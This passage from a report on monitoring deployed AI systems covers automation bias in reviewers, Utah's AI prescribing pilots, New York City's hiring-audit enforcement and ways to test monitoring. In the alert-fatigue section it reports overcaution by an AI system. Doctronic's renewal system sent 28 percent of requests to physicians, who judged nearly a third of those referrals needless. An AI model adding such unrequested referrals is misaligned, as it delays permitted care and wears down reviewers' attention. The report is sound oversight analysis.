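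The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an experiment that did include a comparison without AI, in which wrong recommendations made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were without any AI.

The most dramatic figures come from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82 to 46 percent. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, which is probably far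 more errors than a hospital would tolerate in a real product.

Other studies find much less automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the general public with cadets at the US Military Academy on an identification task. The rate of automation bias, defined as switching to the AI's wrong answer, was 9.0 percent for the public and 3.9 percent for the cadets. The cadets were not better to the same degree at accepting correct advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work, while many of the nine paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake.

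A trial in real clinics also offers some reassurance. It tested a chatbot that prepares patients' cases for specialists. Researchers trained software to tell the notes of physicians who used the chatbot from the notes of those who did not, and the software did little better than chance. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* takes this as evidence that physicians were not copying the chatbot's assessments. But the researchers planted no errors, so the trial doesn't show how physicians would have responded to a wrong assessment.

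Catch rates vary too widely across these studies for a lender to assume that any one of them applies to its own officers. The officers are experts doing their usual work, which should help, but they also have a queue of refusals to clear.

### Explanations and other help

Giving reviewers explanations of a system's output does not necessarily help them catch its errors. In a 2023 study by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 457 US clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy was 73 percent without AI and fell by 11.3 percentage points with a deliberately biased model, which for example leaned towards pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Adding image explanations that highlighted what the model had relied on reduced the loss to 9.1 points, an improvement that could easily be due to chance.

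More recent reviews also find mixed results. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the research as showing that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. The lender's fault shows why ease of checking matters. "Short credit history" was a faithful explanation because the model had used a short history, but that history was wrong. An officer who sees only the reason and the faulty field will confirm the refusal, while one who also sees the applicant's full list of accounts can spot a ten-year-old phone contract in seconds.

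Warning reviewers about particular cases may work better than giving them reasons for the AI's output. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of 72 physicians in which half saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both aids together, so it can't show which one helped. The traffic light could also mislead physicians if all the models made the same mistake.

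Asking people to decide before they see the recommendation also reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. This takes more time because the reviewer has to do the whole task, so the lender might use it for one case in ten.

The effort of disagreeing also affects reviewers' decisions. When Beck and colleagues required participants to type in a correction for each figure they rejected, participants missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so overall accuracy did not fall. The lender should care more about the missed errors, since each one is a person wrongly refused. If overturning a refusal requires a form and confirming it takes one click, the lender should ask for a short written reason for either decision.

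A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference in that experiment. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it, but they also rejected more correct figures. The evidence on first impressions is conflicting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research that early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour, but Beck and colleagues found that people who saw three wrong figures at the start were no more careful afterwards than people who saw three correct ones.

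### Whether review reduces discrimination

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an older experiment in which participants used a risk score to help them make decisions. The score did not make them more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in their decisions. The same work cites a 2018 study of judges in Kentucky, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their old habits. A single measurement soon after the tool was introduced would have misrepresented its lasting effect.

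By contrast, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined four years of decisions in which human judgment reduced a disparity. The workers were deciding which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20 percent disparity in investigation rates between Black and white children, and the workers' decisions reduced it to 9 percent. In interviews, workers said they looked at the whole case and adjusted for the algorithm's limits.

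The lender should therefore calculate override rates separately for each group. Suppose its officers overturn 90 percent of the wrong refusals in group A but only 60 percent of those in group B. They would restore 11 of group A's 12 lost approvals and 96 of group B's 160. Group B's approval rate would rise from 46 to 50.8 percent, and the selection-rate ratio from 0.77 to 0.85. That ratio is just high enough to avoid a required investigation, so the review would look successful even though the officers were treating the two groups differently.

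### Utah's prescribing pilot

An organisation that trusts a system more over time will want to review less of its work. Utah is testing this in a one-year pilot that began in October 2026, in which software from Nolla Health prescribes creams and other topical treatments for acne. The software chooses from treatments approved in advance, using photographs of the patient's face and answers to set questions, and does not handle severe acne.

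*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. The system then prescribes on its own up to the 500th patient, and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards each day. After that, a physician checks a sample every week. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) gives the second threshold as 500 prescriptions, not 500 patients. The difference matters because two prescriptions for one patient provide less evidence than prescriptions for two patients.

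Suppose the physicians find no errors at all. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. The highest error rate that would still produce such a clean record 5 percent of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3 divided by n. This assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only some, the limit has to be divided by the share they catch.

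| Cases without a detected error | Error rate is below, if reviewers catch all errors | Error rate is below, if they catch 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.0% |

It would be slightly suspicious if a reviewer agreed with Nolla Health's system in 100 cases out of 100. The company says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the system's recommendations in earlier cases. If physicians disagreed with 4 percent, the chance of no disagreement in 100 cases would be less than 2 percent. The company should therefore check that such a reviewer is paying attention.

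Even an honest record of 500 clean cases covers only patients like those 500 and the version of the system that treated them. If 25 of them had dark skin, on which inflammation can look different in a photograph, the record would show only that the error rate for such patients is below about 11 percent. An update to the model would require a new count. A serious reaction that affects one patient in 1,000 would not appear among 500 patients about 61 percent of the time. A physician who sees the same photograph and patient's answers as the software cannot detect a medical history that the patient left out.

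Medication for chronic illness carries a further risk, because a renewal that was right when renewals were being reviewed may be wrong for the same patient a year later. In an earlier Utah pilot, the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* reports concern about that pilot for patients whose condition can change rapidly.

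Utah's pilot with the company Legion, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, advances only if physicians agree with enough of its decisions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires agreement with more than 98 percent of the first 250, which physicians review before anything reaches a pharmacy, and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Legion could therefore pass the first step with four disagreements, a result compatible with a true disagreement rate as high as 3.6 percent.

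High agreement is an imperfect target, though, because careful physicians disagree with each other. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91 percent of the renewals that Doctronic's system recommended. Second physicians reviewed the disputed renewals and mostly sided with the system. Legion's drug list is narrower, which may legitimately make agreement higher. But a reviewer who approves everything would also meet the target, and a company that picks its own reviewers has an incentive to pick lenient ones. Planting a few errors among the renewals under review would show whether high agreement comes from the narrower list or from lenient reviewers.

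### Changing the amount of review

The lender can apply the same reasoning to its own officers, with rules that increase review as well as reduce it.

| What monitoring finds | What the lender does |
|---|---|
| A new model version, cut-off or data source | Reviews every refusal the change could affect, and restarts the count of clean cases |
| Selection-rate ratio below 0.84 | Reviews every refusal for the reason that has grown most |
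| Officers catch fewer than 80% of planted errors | Gives each officer fewer cases, and has a colleague reread a sample |
| 300 reviewed refusals in a row without an error | Moves to a random sample of 30 a week |

If reviewers catch 80 percent of wrong refusals, finding no errors in 300 refusals indicates that fewer than about 1.2 percent are wrong. Reviewers checking the weekly sample would almost certainly catch another fault as large as September's, when more than a fifth of these refusals were wrong. But if only 1 percent were wrong, they would find no errors in about three weeks out of four, so applicants must still be able to challenge a refusal.

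### Workload and alert fatigue

The lender's manual review needs nearly two full-time officers. With only one, each refusal would get about 12 minutes instead of 20, and the officer would have to skip part of the review. To plan staffing, the lender needs to know how many cases an officer can review in a day before the catch rate falls. It can find out by planting errors at different times of day and comparing the results.

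Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing warnings after too many of them have proved unnecessary. *Trusting the Tool* calls the result disuse, the opposite of over-reliance, and names false alarms as a frequent cause. A cautious system can cause alert fatigue even when each warning seems prudent. In its first five months, Doctronic's system referred 28 percent of renewal requests to physicians instead of renewing them. The physicians considered 31 percent of these referrals overly cautious, or almost nine for every 100 requests. Slides from the State of Utah describe this overcaution as good, and it is good for safety during a trial. At a larger scale, the physicians might start to approve referrals without careful review.

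Rao and colleagues list the burden on users as an open question in monitoring. The lender can at least track how many warnings each officer receives, how many the officer dismisses within seconds, and how many of those dismissals a second officer would reverse. If most dismissals are correct, the lender should fix the warnings before blaming the officer.

### The dispute over human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people cannot do what these policies expect of them. The policies then make faulty algorithms look acceptable because a person is nominally in charge. Blame can also shift from whoever chose the system to whoever failed to catch its error.

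The campaign group Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) makes related criticisms of Utah's pilots. It objects that physicians review only an initial set of cases, so review becomes occasional instead of continuous, and that clinicians remain professionally liable while AI companies try to avoid equivalent accountability. The group supported the state's medical licensing board, which had called for the Doctronic pilot's suspension. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the board's letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), but the pilot continued.

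Defenders of oversight can answer that these faults come from weak oversight. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have trained overseers with real authority, and to be designed to help those overseers stay aware of automation bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets out two further conditions. The system's behaviour must respond to people's reasons, and that behaviour must be traceable to someone who understood the system and could influence it. If a loan officer can overturn one refusal but cannot report a faulty data field to anyone, neither condition is fully met.

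Utah's rules address part of the problem of blame. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla Health fully responsible for monitoring and bars the company from disclaiming liability in its terms of service for harm caused by the system's outputs. Scrutiny of the Doctronic pilot has also led to changes, including removing one drug, clarifying liability and bringing in outside evaluators, according to the state's slides.

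The critics are right about review that nobody measures. If officers catch 15 percent of a model's errors, their review does not justify using a model that would otherwise be unacceptable. The child welfare results show that people can do much better, so the decision to rely on human review should depend on the catch rate in each case. With every decision, the lender should also log the officer's caseload that day and the time allowed for the review. Otherwise, if a manager halves the review time and an officer then misses an error, the record will name the officer without showing that the time was cut.

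## Checking that monitoring is done and that it works

An organisation can have a monitoring plan, charts and trained reviewers and still miss a fault for months. An auditor, board member or regulator has to test the monitoring itself to find out whether it works.

### Testing a monitoring programme

The most direct test is to insert a known fault and measure how long it takes anyone to notice. The hypothetical lender's internal auditor could feed the monitors a copy of their usual data, with the credit histories shortened for 4.3 percent of the people in it, both applicants and volunteers. The real applications stay untouched. Staff should know that such exercises happen, but not when, and one person outside the team should be ready to end the exercise before anybody halts lending because of the invented fault.

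The auditor records when the alarm went off, when someone opened it and when the owner decided what to do. September's real fault went unnoticed for 30 days. The weekly check of volunteers' records should now catch most similar faults in their first week. But the volunteers are the same people every week, so a fault that affects none of them at first will probably go unnoticed until the monthly figures arrive. One successful test is also weak evidence, because even a programme that catches five planted faults out of five could have a true detection rate as low as 55 percent. The auditor should therefore repeat the test with faults of different kinds and sizes.

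The auditor can also replay a past failure by running the data from that period through today's monitors, day by day, in the order it arrived. A team that chose its thresholds after September's fault will naturally pass a replay of September, so failures from other organisations make a more informative test. For example, Claude Code's memory bug appeared only after a user had been away for more than an hour, so the auditor could check whether any of the lender's chatbot tests resume an old conversation.

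When tracing an alarm to the resulting decision, the auditor should pick the alarm at random from the software's own log, because a team asked for an example will choose a good one. According to the lender's October record, loan officers reviewed every refusal for short credit history from 5 October. The auditor can take 20 refusal letters from that week and check whether each has a matching entry by an officer. The alarms traced should include at least one that the team dismissed. If the team's only explanation is "no issue found", without any figures, the auditor cannot tell whether anyone investigated.

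The lender can compare the faults its monitors find with an independent list of faults from customer complaints. Suppose that in one year the monitors found 30 faults, customers reported 20, and 12 were on both lists. The monitors caught 12 of the 20 reported faults, or 60 percent. If they caught the same share of all faults, there were 30 ÷ 0.60 = 50, and the lender knows about only the 38 on the two lists. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The estimate is too low if obvious faults tend to appear on both lists, and it is useless if complaints get lost before anyone counts them.

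A system missing from the inventory probably has no monitors. The auditor can look for missing systems by comparing the inventory with supplier invoices, software contracts and the outside services that staff computers connect to. This won't find everything, because employees with approved AI tools may still use personal accounts for some queries, as Rao and colleagues note.

Governments have trouble with this test too. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, found that the state had no inventory of the AI it was using, according to Bay News 9's *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI* (2025). City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that New York City still lacked a complete inventory three years after the Comptroller first criticised its AI governance, and that it relied on agencies to report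 their own tools.

### How much monitoring takes place

Muralidharan and colleagues, in a 2024 review cited by Dolin and colleagues, read the public approval documents of 692 AI healthcare devices that the FDA approved between 1995 and 2023. Only 9 percent of the devices had documents that included a prospective study for surveillance after release. This figure does not measure how many devices are monitored, because a manufacturer may monitor a device without mentioning it in these documents, and a planned study may never take place.

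A later count covers more devices but measures clinical testing instead. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* examined every AI device the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. It linked only 34 of the 1,357 to registered prospective trials, and only three to an evaluation of outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or readmission.

Hospitals report more checking than the device documents suggest. Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals and found that 65 percent used predictive models. Of those, 61 percent had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients' data and 44 percent had checked for bias. The answers are self-reported, and a hospital could truthfully say yes after a single check before switching the model on, so the share that checks repeatedly is probably lower.

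Public lists of AI systems are rare outside medicine, so reliable figures across industries are scarce. New York City's hiring law is an exception because it requires employers to publish their results.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced Local Law 144 since 5 July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers may use an automated hiring or promotion tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also post information about the audit and notify candidates that they use the tool.

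Employers largely decide for themselves whether New York City's AI hiring law applies to them. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. The law therefore does not cover an employer that treats a score as one of several equally important factors.

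The published summary must give selection rates by sex, by race and by the two combined, along with the ratio of each group's rate to that of the most selected group. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. If an employer interviews only the top 5 percent, that share is a poor guide to who gets an interview. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool without breaking this particular law.

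In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An outsider cannot tell whether the other employers were breaking the law or had no tool that the law covers.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports from 31 organisations, and these covered only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. They could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some organisations had posted a new audit at the old web address, which erased the earlier results.

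| Problem | Share of the 116 audits |
|---|---|
| No identifiable date of the tool's first use, which the law requires | 86% |
| Race or sex unknown for some applicants | 83% |
| No identifiable job or position | 62% |
| A ratio above 1, which the law's formula cannot produce | 54% |
| A ratio below 0.80 | 53% |

The law lets auditors use invented "test data" when there is too little real data, and 16 percent of the reports used it. In one case the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the audit did not test the tool. Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that includes data on few or none of its own applicants.

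Gerchick and colleagues also calculated how much the missing data could change the ratios. If a tool selected s of a group's n known applicants, and another x applicants did not state their group, the group's selection rate could be anywhere from s / (n + x) to (s + x) / (n + x). Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.80, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.20. Under this extreme assumption, 70 percent of the ratios in the published audits that disclosed enough data could have been below 0.80. If the unknown applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share was 28 percent.

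In June 2025 the DCWP's commissioner told the City Council that the agency had not received a significant number of complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). When the State Comptroller's auditors tested the complaint line, 75 percent of their calls never reached the DCWP, according to their December 2025 report on the first two years of enforcement. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The small number of complaints was therefore not evidence that employers were complying.

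The DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. All 32 companies came from researchers' and campaigners' lists of employers with published audits, so the sample excluded any employer that had ignored the law entirely.

The DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly and to check whether employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to investigate why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations nobody had complained about, or to pursue all the potential violations the auditors had found. Timko and Schmidt argue that stricter enforcement is coming. Their firm, DCI, sells these bias audits and so stands to gain from it, but the refusals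 they report do little to support their argument.

Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner of the DCWP in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency now has more money and staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among its early priorities. Levine has said that the city's approach to AI will emphasise enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. Repeating the test calls and checking the same 391 employers again could partly answer whether these changes have made employers comply.

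### Why programmes fail

Participants in NIST's workshops named cost as a reason organisations avoid monitoring. The lender can estimate when monitoring pays for itself. A full-time analyst on a loan officer's wage costs about €75,000 a year, and September's fault cost €47,000 a month in lost profit, so the post pays for itself if the analyst shortens such faults by a total of about seven weeks a year. In a year without faults, the post looks like a waste of money. The calculation also leaves out what wrongly refused applicants lose, because those losses never appear in the lender's accounts.

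Qualified staff are hard to find even when there is money to hire them. One participant warned that an organisation without enough AI experts could end up with "blind spots and overconfidence". In New York City, the commissioner testified that the DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. But lack of resources wasn't the only problem, since the Comptroller's auditors found that the agency hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations.

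A supplier that spends six weeks building monitoring tools may lose a sale to a competitor that ships immediately. Participants told NIST that suppliers have no incentive to build such tools unless customers will pay for them. Internal procedures can also cause delays. One participant described waiting months for permission to run a field study that was exempt from the usual rules on human subjects.

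Rao and colleagues also report that participants raised the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to get. The lender has daily figures on missing fields and yearly figures on defaults, so it could easily spend most of its meetings on missing fields. A board member can check for this by listing the three worst things the system could do to somebody and asking which measure would detect each one.

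Participants also mentioned Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people are under pressure to improve it. Suppose the lender ties a manager's bonus to keeping the selection-rate ratio above 0.84. In September it approved 920 of group B's 2,000 applicants, and the ratio was 0.77. If staff had talked 200 of the weakest group B applicants out of applying, the group's approval rate would have risen to 51 percent (920 of 1,800) and the ratio to 0.85, without any additional loans to group B. The lender can make this harder by counting enquiries as well as applications, and it should not tie bonuses to any figure it uses as an alarm.

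A monitoring team may also find a fault and be unable to act on it. If the lender's analyst had reported to the head of lending, who wanted to wait another month, the lender would probably have waited. An auditor can ask when the team last stopped or delayed something the business wanted. If it has not done so in several years, the systems may have been faultless, but the team more likely lacks the standing to object.

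### Internal teams, outside auditors and public reports

Only internal monitoring can catch a fault within days, because nobody else sees the data every day. But the people who do it work for an employer that may prefer not to know about faults. One participant in NIST's workshops asked how anyone can trust internal compliance monitoring "when there are many compliance failures".

Outside auditors are more independent, but they depend on the organisation for access and usually for payment. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York City's rules largely let auditors decide how to gain access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that graded tools as having "passed" various standards, even when demographic data were missing for most applicants. They found no published audit in which this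 auditor had failed a tool. This could be because audits of tools that fail are never published, but then readers can learn very little from a published pass.

Public reporting works badly when it relies on someone recognising that AI contributed to a harm. The FDA's MAUDE database collects reports of problems with medical devices. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined its reports on AI devices authorised from 2010 through 2023 and found much of the information missing, vague or misleading. The database does not record whether a model was trained on data that represented the patients it is used on.

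Low numbers in such a database are hard to interpret. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers devices cleared between September 1995 and July 2023. It found adverse events reported for 5.2 percent of them and recalls of 5.8 percent, both lower than for comparable devices without AI. The AI devices may be safer, or doctors may not report the software when it fails to mark a tumour and they miss it too.

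Publishing audits was still useful in New York City. Although the posted audits were poor, university researchers, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Comptroller used them to find faults that the responsible agency had missed. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive of audits in a standard format, which would have saved them most of their searching.

An organisation should put most of its money into internal monitoring and hire outsiders mainly to test it. At a lender, for example, an outside auditor can plant faults, sample alarms at random and search the invoices for unlisted systems. These tests can show whether the lender would notice a future fault, while recalculating last year's approval ratio from a file that the lender prepared adds little. The lender could then publish how many faults the auditor planted and how long it took to find each one.

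### Whether monitoring reduces harm

No published study appears to have shown that monitoring deployed AI systems reduces harm to people. Such a study would have to compare similar organisations with and without monitoring and count the people harmed in each.

The closest evidence that monitoring works is indirect. Davis and colleagues' drift detector prompted updates that improved some surgical models, but this was shown only on past records. Statistical alarms detect artificial faults in experiments, but few researchers have evaluated them in live use. OpenAI and Anthropic both ended real faults by withdrawing changes, which shows that finding a fault can limit the harm, though both companies relied heavily on users' complaints to find the faults.

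A good trial of monitoring would be difficult to run. Suppose 40 hospitals take part for a year, half of them use a new monitoring programme, and each hospital has a serious fault about once every two years. Each half would have about ten faults. Even if monitoring cut the average time to detection from 30 days to 10, the difference would be only about twice its standard error, assuming that delays vary about as much as their average. Showing that monitoring reduced deaths would take far more hospitals. The researchers would also have to look for faults in the unmonitored hospitals, and they could hardly let a fault continue once they found it.

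Monitoring can also do harm. It takes staff away from other work, and Han and Qu's forecasting experiment showed that automatic responses to false alarms can make a model much worse.

The case for monitoring therefore rests mainly on reasoning. Nobody can repair a fault they don't know about, and many faults harm more people the longer they last. September's fault led to about 172 wrongful refusals a month. Finding it in seven days instead of 30 would have prevented roughly 130 of them, if the lender had acted at once. A board can't measure the harm its monitoring prevented, but it can ask how many days the last planted fault went unnoticed and how many people a real one would have affected in that time.
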